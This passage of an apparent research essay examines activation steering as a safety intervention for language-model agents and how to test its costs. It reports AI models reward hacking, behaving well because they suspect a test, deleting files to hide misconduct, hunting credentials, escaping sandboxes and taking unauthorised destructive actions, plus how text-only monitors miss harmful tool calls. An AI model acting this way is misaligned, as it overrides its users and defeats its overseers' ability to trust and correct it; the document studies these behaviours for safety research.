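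A direct test is possible because Meek and colleagues capped their reward-hacking direction in Qwen3.5-27B, the model in which TACT improved scores. Their impossible programming tasks are altered versions of ordinary problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, so an experimenter could give the agent the same problems with correct tests and then move on to SWE-bench Verified. The threshold would be the one that reduced hacking enough on separate data, with no adjustment afterwards to protect the coding score. Each task would then run under three conditions:

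- no steering;
- the safety cap;
- a cap along a random direction that changes the activations as much.

If only the safety cap reduced the number of solved tasks, the direction would contain something the agent needs for honest programming. If both caps reduced it, the problem would be the disturbance that capping causes, and a gentler rule might help. The experimenter would also have to read the solutions, because a drop in passes could mean that the agent cheated less rather than programmed worse.

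*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* gives another reason not to rely on the headline rate alone. An ordinary steering vector often protected Qwen3-8B from malicious tools by making the attack less salient rather than by making the model refuse. Such a vector might also reduce the salience of text the agent needs, and the paper calls for tests of capability on benign tasks.

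Evaluations should count more than solved tasks, because a coding agent can also do harm by changing code it should leave alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the right response is to change nothing. A safety intervention could make an agent better or worse at leaving code alone without affecting its SWE-bench score.

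A finding by Meek and colleagues gives reason to suspect such an effect. Their direction for hacking and their direction for declining to hack had a cosine similarity of 0.35. Both kinds of passage usually come just before a tool call, and the researchers suggest that the shared part reflects the end of a stretch of reasoning. Subtracting one direction from the other removed that part. A safety vector built from hacking passages alone would keep it, so steering with that vector might shift the point at which the agent stops reasoning and acts. Projecting the vector onto TACT's two drift axes would be a quick first check, though only full runs could show whether the overlap is harmful.

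## Interventions a frontier developer has run on its own models

Outside researchers mostly steer open-weight models because only the company running a model on its own servers can change that model's activations. Anthropic has steered several of its frontier models in agentic scenarios, and it describes the results in system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. It did this to study the models, which is less demanding than using an intervention in a product because a researcher can steer almost strongly enough to break the model and discard the runs where it does break.

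### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

A model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Anthropic calls this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, behaved well in all 100 scenarios in one set, but in over 80% of its responses it wrote that it suspected a test. To find out whether this suspicion caused the good behaviour, Anthropic weakened the suspicion by steering and ran the scenarios again, as the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes.

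The researchers used two kinds of steering vector. Some came from pairs of short prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary situation. The others were sparse-autoencoder features for related concepts, such as fiction or suspicious content. The researchers steered away from one vector at a time, at every token, and repeated the experiment with ten random features as a control.

The scenarios were *honeypots*, which give a model an opportunity to do something wrong and apparently get away with it. Steering with each of the vectors reduced the number of responses that mentioned a test. With some vectors, Sonnet 4.5 also began to take harmful actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Most of the other vectors gave rates between 0 and 5%. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

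None of the random features led to a harmful action. If each was tested on all 100 scenarios, that is 1,000 runs, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain eight or nine harmful actions in 100. But the random features are a fair control only for the other features, which had the same length. The vectors from prompt pairs varied in length, so some may have disturbed the model more than the random features did.

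The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, sabotage rose from zero to a few percent, or only one or a few cases. In tests involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly, but not entirely, because it recognises tests.

### An action with no reasoning before it

In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is about to expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 emphatically refused to delete anything. When the researchers steered it away from a vector for testing, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

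The steered model wrote nothing about whether it should delete them. Anthropic notes that this is unusual, since unsteered models normally discuss such an action before taking it. It suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every action available in the scenario without considering the ethics, or may have made the model worse at reasoning.

Under the second explanation, the harmful action would result from a kind of capability loss. An experimenter could test for this with harmless tasks that also require the model to stop and think, such as noticing that a file it is about to overwrite contains somebody else's unsaved work. If the steered model missed those problems too, the steering would have damaged its judgement in general. Anthropic's honeypots can't distinguish between the two explanations because each honeypot combines an ethical problem with a practical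 one.

The example also shows why an evaluator can't rely on what a model writes. A monitor that searched the text for bad intentions would have found none, and only the tool calls revealed the deletion. In another scenario, a steered Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a dataset was off limits under company policy and then trained a model on it anyway. Similarly, in Gupta and colleagues' example, Gemma refused in words while making the forbidden call. An evaluation of a steered agent therefore needs to check the actions and the final state of the files, and to measure how often the agent deliberates before doing something irreversible.

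A model may suspect a test without saying so in its text. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never mentioned a test in the file-deletion scenario, yet steering against the idea that it was being tested changed what it did. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In audits, the descriptions or the model's own text showed evaluation awareness in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without the model mentioning it. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, the tool found evaluation awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

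### How much steering the models tolerated

Anthropic also steered its models during *automated audits*, in which another language model sets up a scenario, plays the user and the tools over many turns, and looks for bad behaviour. Anthropic had to steer Sonnet 4.5 less strongly in the audits than in the honeypots to keep the model from degrading.

This is the most direct evidence from a frontier model that models tolerate less steering in longer interactions. But it is a single remark, and Anthropic doesn't report either steering strength. The audits and honeypots also differed in more than length, so other features of the scenarios may have contributed.

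The same kind of experiment appears in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The strengths in this table are fractions of the average length of the residual stream vector at the model's middle layer.

| Model | Steering strength in audits | Misaligned behaviour when steered against evaluation awareness | Effect of the control vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Rose with several vectors | Well below the strongest effects |
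| Opus 4.5 | 0.25 at the middle layer | Rose modestly | Similar but weaker |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.1 at all layers | Rose moderately with one vector of four | Substantially smaller |
| Mythos Preview | 0.1 at all layers | Rose moderately with all three vectors | Smaller or not significant |

For the last three models, the researchers chose roughly the highest strength at which degenerate or strange outputs stayed negligible. The 0.1 in the last two rows isn't necessarily gentler than the 0.25 used for Opus 4.5, because the residual stream carries each addition forward to later layers. Ten layers of steering at 0.1 would add up to the full average length if their vectors pointed the same way. So we can't tell from these numbers whether newer models tolerate more or less steering.

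The controls for Opus 4.5 are a reason for caution in interpreting any of these results, because random features also made the model behave somewhat worse. Anthropic infers that part of the effect came from pushing the model into unfamiliar states. On two other tests, of sycophancy and of willingness to help deceive a user, random vectors sometimes changed the score as much as the chosen ones did. Without controls, an experimenter would have attributed all of these changes to evaluation awareness.

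For the next card, the researchers replaced the random features with vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These vectors had much smaller effects, but the model and the steered layers also changed, so the new controls may not explain the difference.

In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, steering mainly increased cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests indicate. Alternatively, the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, so suppressing that question would remove a defence that also works outside tests. This second reading would undermine the use of steering to make evaluations more realistic, because the steered model would be worse at resisting misuse than the deployed one.

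In tests of more serious misconduct, Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed anyone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime, with or without steering. This lack of change could mean that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, or that steering failed to suppress the recognition. In some of these tests the model mentioned evaluation much less often under steering, which makes the first explanation more likely. But steering could have suppressed only the model's tendency to mention a test.

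### One capability benchmark

The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also report a capability test under steering, this time to check whether the models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic steered the models away from evaluation awareness, and separately away from refusal, on multiple-choice biology questions from the LAB-Bench benchmark. If the models had been hiding knowledge, their scores should have risen. Anthropic found no significant change in either model.

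This is also modest evidence that steering at the highest strength the models tolerated didn't cause a large loss of knowledge. That is somewhat reassuring, because most of the other evidence comes from much smaller models. But a small loss could have gone undetected, and a gain from reduced sandbagging could have offset a loss. Each question took a single answer, so the developer's published capability check has the same limitation as the one for capping on the Assistant Axis.

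Anthropic also doesn't report how many of Sonnet 4.5's transcripts were degenerate. The researchers used a classifier to remove transcripts full of nonsense before calculating the rates of harmful behaviour. That makes sense for estimating what a coherent model would do, but a developer would need to count the removed transcripts to measure how much the intervention damaged the model.

Anthropic continued this work in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which includes a steering experiment on *grader awareness*, a model's awareness that something will score its work. Steering against grader awareness affected how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. The need for such experiments is also growing. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models, though this has had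 only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Calm vectors and destructive commands

The steering experiments closest to ordinary agentic work concern destructive actions in coding sessions. An early version of Mythos Preview sometimes did things its users hadn't authorised, such as deleting files they wanted to keep or changing a live database when they had only asked a diagnostic question. Anthropic collected real internal sessions where this had happened, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times with different steering vectors.

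Three groups of vectors had reliable effects:

| Vectors steered towards | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as perfectionist, cautious and analytical | More | Fewer |

Anthropic found the result for emotions somewhat unexpected. It suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while the other two groups push it to stop and think, which usually makes the risks of an action more salient. Similarly, in unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a turn in which the model stopped to think, and the reverse was true of the other two groups.

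A developer who steered a model to sound calmer could therefore make it more reckless as an agent. Neither a test of tone nor a benchmark of knowledge or maths would reveal this. The side effect seems to depend on how much the model thinks before it acts, and Du and colleagues showed in much smaller models that steering can directly change the length of reasoning.

Steering a model to deliberate more could prevent deleted files but leave more tasks unfinished, since Sui and colleagues improved coding agents partly by steering them away from overthinking. Anthropic measured only what the model did at the next decision, not whether it eventually completed the task.

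Anthropic also reports each effect as the difference between steering towards a vector and steering away from it. Any damage that both cause cancels out, so the difference doesn't measure it.

### Two ways to stop the same action

The effect of steering can't always be predicted from its direction. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

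While it did this, a feature that the researchers labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering away from the feature reduced the credential hunting, as one would expect. But steering towards it also reduced the hunting, well before the model became incoherent. The two interventions worked differently:

- When the researchers steered away from the feature, the model didn't consider searching memory and continued with the task by ordinary means.
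- When they steered towards it, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. Weak steering towards it would make the model more likely to consider the action, while stronger steering would increase the disapproval and lead to refusal. In some other scenarios, the rate of misaligned actions did rise at moderate steering strengths and then fall at higher ones.

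The S-shaped curve that Pinto fitted to refusal rates can't describe such a pattern, because it moves in only one direction. A developer who tested two or three strengths could conclude that a vector was dangerous, harmless or protective, depending on which strengths they chose. Moving from chat to an agent scaffold could make this worse. If the scaffold made the model respond less strongly to the vector, a strength that produced refusals in chat might instead make the risky action more likely in the agent.

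The two interventions would also affect capability differently, even if they prevented the same number of harmful actions. A model that continues by ordinary means can still fix the bug, whereas one that refuses can't. And because the feature concerns risky code in general, steering towards it might cause refusals in legitimate security work. A safety score that counts only credential searches wouldn't measure these differences.

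### Whether steering will keep working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, argues that developers shouldn't depend on these methods for long, particularly for steering against evaluation awareness. The model recovers from steering that is too weak and loses its abilities if steering is too strong, so steering is useful only between those two strengths. The post predicts that this range will narrow and eventually disappear as models get better at noticing and correcting odd text in their own output.

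One experiment, run with Claude's help, tried to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes toward a wrong answer. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon), and the steering vector was the difference between the model's states at "owl" and at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. As the steering strength was raised step by step, the experiment measured how often each model answered "owl" and how it scored on five simple programming problems. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths where they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent first, so no strength worked. On two further questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that worked also narrowed as model size increased.

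The post also cites cases, studied by McKenzie and colleagues, in which Llama 3.3 70B recovered from steering. These cases fit the argument but were rare.

This is weak evidence for a prediction about frontier models. With five programming problems, a single failure changes the score by 20 points, and a vector from one pair of sentences is a crude way to steer a model. Making a model state a falsehood is also an unusual goal. In the discussion below the post, the author suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make this kind of steering harder without affecting other kinds. One commenter reports steering Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with a different method and seeing no clear limit. The author accepts that better methods might help, but says developers would then have to keep finding new ones as models improve.

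Anthropic's experiments are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Steering still reduced mentions of testing in Mythos Preview, a far more capable model than any Gemma, at a strength that caused almost no degenerate output. But the range between the lowest strength that has the intended effect and the highest that leaves the model coherent may be narrowing. Anthropic could check this by applying one fixed method to each new model and publishing both strengths.

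Longer tasks could narrow the usable range of steering strengths even within one model. Sonnet 4.5 tolerated less steering in long audits than in honeypots, so the upper limit was lower in the audits. If the lower limit stayed the same, the usable range would have shrunk. If the lower limit also fell, as it may have for several models in Pinto's short refusal tests, that would offset some of the narrowing.

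### From research tool to product

Anthropic's researchers wanted the strongest effect they could get while the model stayed coherent, whereas a developer releasing a product would want the weakest intervention that prevents enough harm. The experiments covered tens or hundreds of scenarios, while a product handles a vast number of requests, including types that nobody tested. Researchers can also discard nonsensical transcripts that would reach customers in a product.

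Damage that is "negligible" on single prompts can therefore matter in a long agentic task. Suppose steering makes 0.5% of a model's responses degenerate. A test on 100 prompts would contain no degenerate responses about 61% of the time, so that steering strength would often look safe. But an agent that takes 200 steps would produce at least one degenerate response in about 63% of its tasks, if the failures are independent. The agent might recover from many of them.

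In 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge very high in Golden Gate Claude, an entertaining public demonstration of strong steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that the model constantly brought up the bridge inappropriately, and a commenter remembers it trying to change the subject and occasionally succeeding for a while. The demonstration showed that features influence behaviour, but Anthropic made no attempt to preserve the model's usefulness.

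Anthropic came closest to announcing an activation intervention in an ordinary product in June 2026, when the first version of the Fable 5 system card described a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier models. The safeguard would detect requests about work such as building training infrastructure and make the model less effective at them, without telling the user. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the card named the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains a small number of additional or existing weights.

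The secrecy drew heavy criticism, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible. Two days after releasing the card, Anthropic updated it to describe a safeguard that instead passes these requests to an Opus model.

The original passage lists steering as one of several methods without specifying which were in use, so it doesn't establish that a steering vector ever ran in Fable 5. As of 7 October 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed publicly that it runs an activation intervention in a released model. Anthropic and other developers could be using one without disclosing it.

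The withdrawn safeguard would also have been an unusually easy use of steering, because it was meant to make the model worse at certain tasks. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune, so the detector would have left nearly all requests unaffected. A safety intervention applied at every token would instead have to run throughout everyone's long tasks without reducing the model's abilities.

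Hidden steering can also mislead outside evaluators. A researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development under the original policy could have been testing a deliberately weakened model without knowing it. Comparing its score with an unsteered copy's would reveal the difference, but only the developer can run that copy.

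## The tests a frontier developer would run before adoption

A developer that wanted to put an activation intervention into a product could mostly use existing tests. Developers run each new model on long tasks before release and publish the scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has sections on terminal work, computer use, customer service, a simulated business and retrieval from long texts. These tests are used to compare models, and the gaps between models are often large. An intervention may change a model's scores by only a point or two, so measuring any loss in performance takes more runs and stricter controls.

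### Benchmarks for six kinds of long task

| Kind of task | Benchmark | What a lower score under steering could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam without tools (expert-level academic questions) | Reasoning traces that stop too soon, loop or miss their own mistakes |
| Terminal work and coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierSWE v2 | Errors that build up over many commands and edits |
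| Computer use | OSWorld-Verified (tasks in ordinary desktop programs) | Misread screenshots and clicks in the wrong place |
| Tool use with a simulated user | τ³-bench (customer service) | Needless refusals, needless questions and broken company rules |
| Long-context retrieval | MRCR v2 and GraphWalks | Attention lost to irrelevant text |
| Long conversation | MRCR v2, with the steered model writing the earlier replies | Damage that the model's own steered text causes later |

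Computer use needs its own test because screenshots put images into the context. Researchers usually compute steering vectors from text, so an intervention applied at every token could disturb the activations at image positions without changing scores on any text benchmark.

The simulated user in τ³-bench is also useful because it can answer the model's questions. One of the models in Lasnier and colleagues' tests may have failed harmless tasks by asking for confirmation when nobody was there to reply. In τ³-bench, another language model plays the customer, so a needless question uses up a turn instead of causing the model to fail the task.

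In MRCR v2, the model receives a long conversation containing many similar requests, such as several for a poem about the same animal, and must reproduce one particular reply. In GraphWalks, it receives a context filled with links between points in a network and must follow many of them to produce one answer. Both are harder than finding a single fact in a document, the task on which Luo and colleagues measured a 25-point loss.

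Neither test covers long conversation properly, because the model under test didn't write the earlier replies. A developer could have the steered model write them and then ask the same question. The trip-planning test proposed earlier, in which a program checks the final itinerary against the user's first message, would measure usefulness more directly.

The developer should report these scores separately, since an average could hide a loss in one area. AllThings.How, a technology site, reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 showed notable losses in long-context retrieval, although the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. An intervention could also raise one score while lowering another.

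### Benchmarks that have lost value

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. In July, it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also close to the maximum. In a June comparison by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

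Small losses are harder to detect when the baseline score is high. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds of success enough to take a model from 60% to 58%. The same change in log-odds would take a model from 95.5% to about 95.1%, and detecting that drop would take more than five times as many runs as detecting the first.

Benchmarks for long reasoning have also become outdated quickly. When GPT-5.5 launched, Claude Opus 4.7 led it on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, with only 39.6%, according to BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, which maintains the set, declared it saturated in September 2026. Humanity's Last Exam left more room for improvement in June, when Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools. But it tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so a developer should also measure trace length and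 how often the model corrects itself.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OSWorld-Verified are in between, with Mythos 5 scoring 88.0% and 85.0% respectively. They can still reveal large losses, but FrontierSWE v2 is better for detecting small ones in coding. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists November scores of 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

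A lower score can also mean that the model has stopped cheating. *AgentCompass* (2026), an evaluation toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, flagged suspected reward hacking in 39% of GLM-5.2's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and in under 1% of DeepSeek-V4-pro's. These figures probably overstate the cheating, because the analysis counts any action that looks like hacking, even if it didn't cause the success.

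Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, may have a similar problem. According to AllThings.How, Claude Opus 4.8 scored below older releases because it was less willing to bluff. A developer would need to read some of the low-scoring runs before deciding whether a drop in score meant the intervention had made the model worse.

### Which runs to compare

The basic comparison is between the same model with and without the intervention, but that can't show whether the particular direction matters or whether a simpler method would work as well. The developer would need at least five conditions:

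- no intervention;
- the intervention at several strengths, including some below and above the intended one;
- random directions that change the activations by the same amount;
- a system prompt with the same safety effect;
- a fine-tuned version of the same model with the same safety effect.

Several strengths are necessary because Pinto found that one strength can have very different effects in chat and in an agent.

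The developer would need to try several versions of the prompt and the fine-tuned model to find ones that match the intervention on safety. Suppose the intervention reduces unsafe tool calls from 10% to 4% and lowers task success by 2 points, while a prompt reduces them to 6% and lowers task success by 1 point. Neither is clearly better. The developer could strengthen the prompt until it also reached 4% and then compare task success. If no prompt reached 4%, that would be a good argument for the intervention.

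A change to the scaffold may be a stronger alternative to steering than a prompt is. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks under hundreds of configurations. Asking an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it checked its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. A tool that requires approval might do more than a prompt or a steering vector to stop an agent from deleting files without permission.

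Everything else, including the scaffold, should stay the same. In *AgentCompass*'s tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44% of SWE-bench Multilingual with one scaffold and 63% with another. That difference is far larger than the losses a developer would be looking for.

The steered and unsteered models also need the same token budget. Because steering can lengthen reasoning, the developer should test a generous budget as well as the usual one. A time limit would be misleading if the steered model ran on slower software. Budgets are also easy to misreport. Anthropic had to correct its card for Claude Opus 4.8, which listed a one-million-token limit for an evaluation that had none.

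Three settings matter for an agent. The model can run without thinking, think at each step with its earlier reasoning kept, or think at each step while the scaffold discards the reasoning before the next one. Wiedmann and colleagues treat these as separate configurations. Comparing them on a steered model would help show whether damage spreads through old reasoning. If success fell only when the scaffold kept the reasoning, the altered text or its cached states would be the likely cause.

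The test should also use the product's cache rules. A developer could pause some runs long enough for the server to delete the KV cache, then resume them. If success or safety dropped after the pause, that would suggest the server had recomputed the earlier tokens without the intervention.

### What to record besides success

Two sets of runs can have the same average success but be very different to use. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran each task eight times and reported three numbers:

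- Pass@1, the average success rate of a single run;
- Pass@8, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight runs;
- the number of tasks that the model solved in all eight runs.

In eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once but none every time. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 59.4% at least once and 16.4% every time. Customers usually run an agent once, so the share solved every time is closer to what they would call reliability.

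An intervention can make a model much less reliable while barely changing its average success rate. Suppose a model always solves 200 particular tasks, and an intervention lowers its chance of solving each one to 97%. Its average on those tasks falls by only 3 points, but its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row falls to 0.97⁸, or about 78%. The model would therefore solve only about 157 of the 200 tasks on all eight attempts.

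The number of tasks solved on every run depends on how many runs each task gets, so both conditions need the same number of runs. This measure counts only complete success, so a developer who wants to know why reliability fell would also need to examine the trajectories.

The developer should count invalid tool calls, needless refusals, steps and tokens in each trajectory. *AgentCompass* also flags repeated calls, empty outputs and replies that mix languages. Its results suggest that different models tend to fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-pro mostly repeated text and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated tool calls, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly produced empty outputs. An intervention might make a model's usual failure more common or cause a new one.

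A developer would need to average step and token counts separately for solved and failed tasks. Otherwise an intervention that made the model give up early would seem to make it more efficient.

In a live product, a developer can't count the effects of steering as easily as those of a classifier that blocks requests, because each block is logged. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), for example, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer safety blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three Anthropic products. An intervention applied at every token produces no such log entry, and the answer it changed may look normal. The developer would have to compare steered requests with similar unsteered ones to find out what had changed.

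### Measuring the safety benefit on the same tasks

The safety benefit can also differ between short and long tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single prompts slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In multi-turn conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer who tested only single prompts would have missed both of these multi-turn changes.

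The same card shows why one test should include both harmful and legitimate requests. As an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. Steering that made it refuse more malicious tasks might also make it help with fewer legitimate ones, as largely happened in Gupta and colleagues' experiment on tool calls.

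Anthropic already has long safety tests that would suit this purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes wider testing that includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The company also ran its newest models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security gives these rates for using credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

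| Model | Scenarios in which it did so |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 already has a low escape rate, so an intervention has little room to improve it. The test is large enough to detect a halving of that rate, which takes about 1,500 independent runs in each condition. But halving it would prevent an escape in another 1.5% of these artificial scenarios, which might not justify even a small loss of performance on all users' ordinary work.

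Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 wrote more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If an intervention changed how often a model suspected a test, the safety comparison could be wrong in either direction. The developer should therefore measure this suspicion in every condition, using the model's activations as well as its text.

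### How many runs a small loss takes

Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks without the intervention and 58% with it. If every run is independent, the number needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.58, each condition needs about 9,500 runs.

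Much of that variation has nothing to do with the intervention, because some tasks are easy and others are hard. Running both conditions on the same tasks removes this source of noise. Suppose the tasks fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of tasks | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Sometimes solved | 40% | 50% | 45% |
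| Never solved | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | 100% | 60% | 58% |

Only the middle group varies from run to run. For a task in that group, the variance of the difference between one steered run and one unsteered run is

0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4975

Averaged over all the tasks, this is 0.199, compared with 0.4836 in the calculation for independent runs. The number of runs needed falls in the same proportion, to about 3,900 in each condition. A benchmark with 500 tasks would reach that number with eight runs of each task per condition.

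The mixture in this example is roughly realistic, since MiMo-V2.5-Base solved about 43% of tasks in some but not all of its eight runs. Pairing would help less if repeated runs varied more. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts. If they accounted for the same share here, pairing would reduce the number of runs from 9,500 to about 5,100.

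Using the same random seed in both conditions probably wouldn't reduce the number much further, because the two runs soon have little in common after steering changes one token.

The tasks that the model always solves are useful for detecting damage from a real intervention, even though only the middle group contributes information in this example. If a model fails a task that it solved in many earlier runs, the failure is unlikely to be chance.

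Running each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks about 44 times would provide enough runs, but the result would apply only to those 89 tasks. Suppose an intervention makes the model always fail 6% of all tasks of this kind and always succeed on another 4%, so that the average loss is again 2 points. The developer would need about 1,950 different tasks to establish that loss for tasks of this kind in general, however many times each one ran.

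Longer tasks can make damage easier to see. Detecting the drop from 37% to 20% in the earlier 200-step example would take about 110 independent runs in each condition, compared with about 11,300 single-step tests. The long runs wouldn't save computation, since 110 of them can contain 22,000 steps, but they would also test how well the agent repairs its errors.

The developer should also decide in advance how much loss is acceptable and, as Raj did, require the confidence interval to stay within that limit. Showing that a harmless intervention lowers performance by less than 2 points takes about as many runs as detecting a 2-point loss.

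A frontier developer could manage this many runs, though it would be a lot for a university. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PACE* that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, 4,000 runs in each of five conditions would cost about $24,000. A full plan with six kinds of task, thinking on and off, and a flagship model such as Fable 5.2 would cost several times more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens.

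### Predicting long tasks from short ones

Running every strength on every long benchmark would be wasteful, and PACE offers a possible shortcut. It predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from 100 short questions. Song and colleagues began with 19 ordinary benchmarks and the scores of 14 models. For each agent benchmark, they chose questions in two ways. Some had scores that rose or fell most closely with the agent score across the models. Others also captured the main patterns in how the models differed across all the questions. A regression then gives each question a weight:

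predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where x₁ is the model's score on the first question, and so on. To test the method, the researchers left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the others, and predicted the missing score.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
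| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |

These results are impressive for 100 questions, especially since getting equally good predictions from a random sample of the agent tasks would cost roughly 100 times as much. Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to compare training checkpoints and settings before paying for full agent runs. Choosing a steering strength looks like a similar problem.

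The errors are as large as the losses that a developer would want to detect. That isn't necessarily fatal, because the developer needs the difference between two predictions for the same model:

predicted loss = w₁(x₁ − x₁′) + … + w₁₀₀(x₁₀₀ − x₁₀₀′)

where x′ is the score with steering. If PACE overestimates a model by 3 points with and without steering, the error cancels out.

The more serious problem is that the weights come from differences between models. A model with more training and better data tends to be better at many things at once, so almost any hard question can help predict its agent score. An intervention can damage one ability without affecting the others, so the relation between question answers and agent score may no longer hold.

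To predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, PACE uses 100 questions, of which 65 test understanding of images and only 7 test code generation, although the benchmark consists of fixing code from text. Song and colleagues explain that most of their models could already handle the coding questions, while the visual ones distinguished better between models. If steering impaired coding but not performance on visual puzzles, the predicted score would barely change. Only three of the questions involve recovering from errors, one of the abilities most likely to matter in a long task.

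Lasnier and colleagues found this kind of mismatch. Steering barely changed OLMo-3-7B's score on BFCL, one of the 19 benchmarks from which PACE draws its questions, but ruined its performance on harmless agent tasks. Qin and colleagues found a similar mismatch without steering, in which agent tests distinguished between checkpoints from a single training run even when conventional benchmarks changed only marginally. Those benchmarks weren't weighted to predict agent scores, so Qin and colleagues' result is indirect evidence about PACE.

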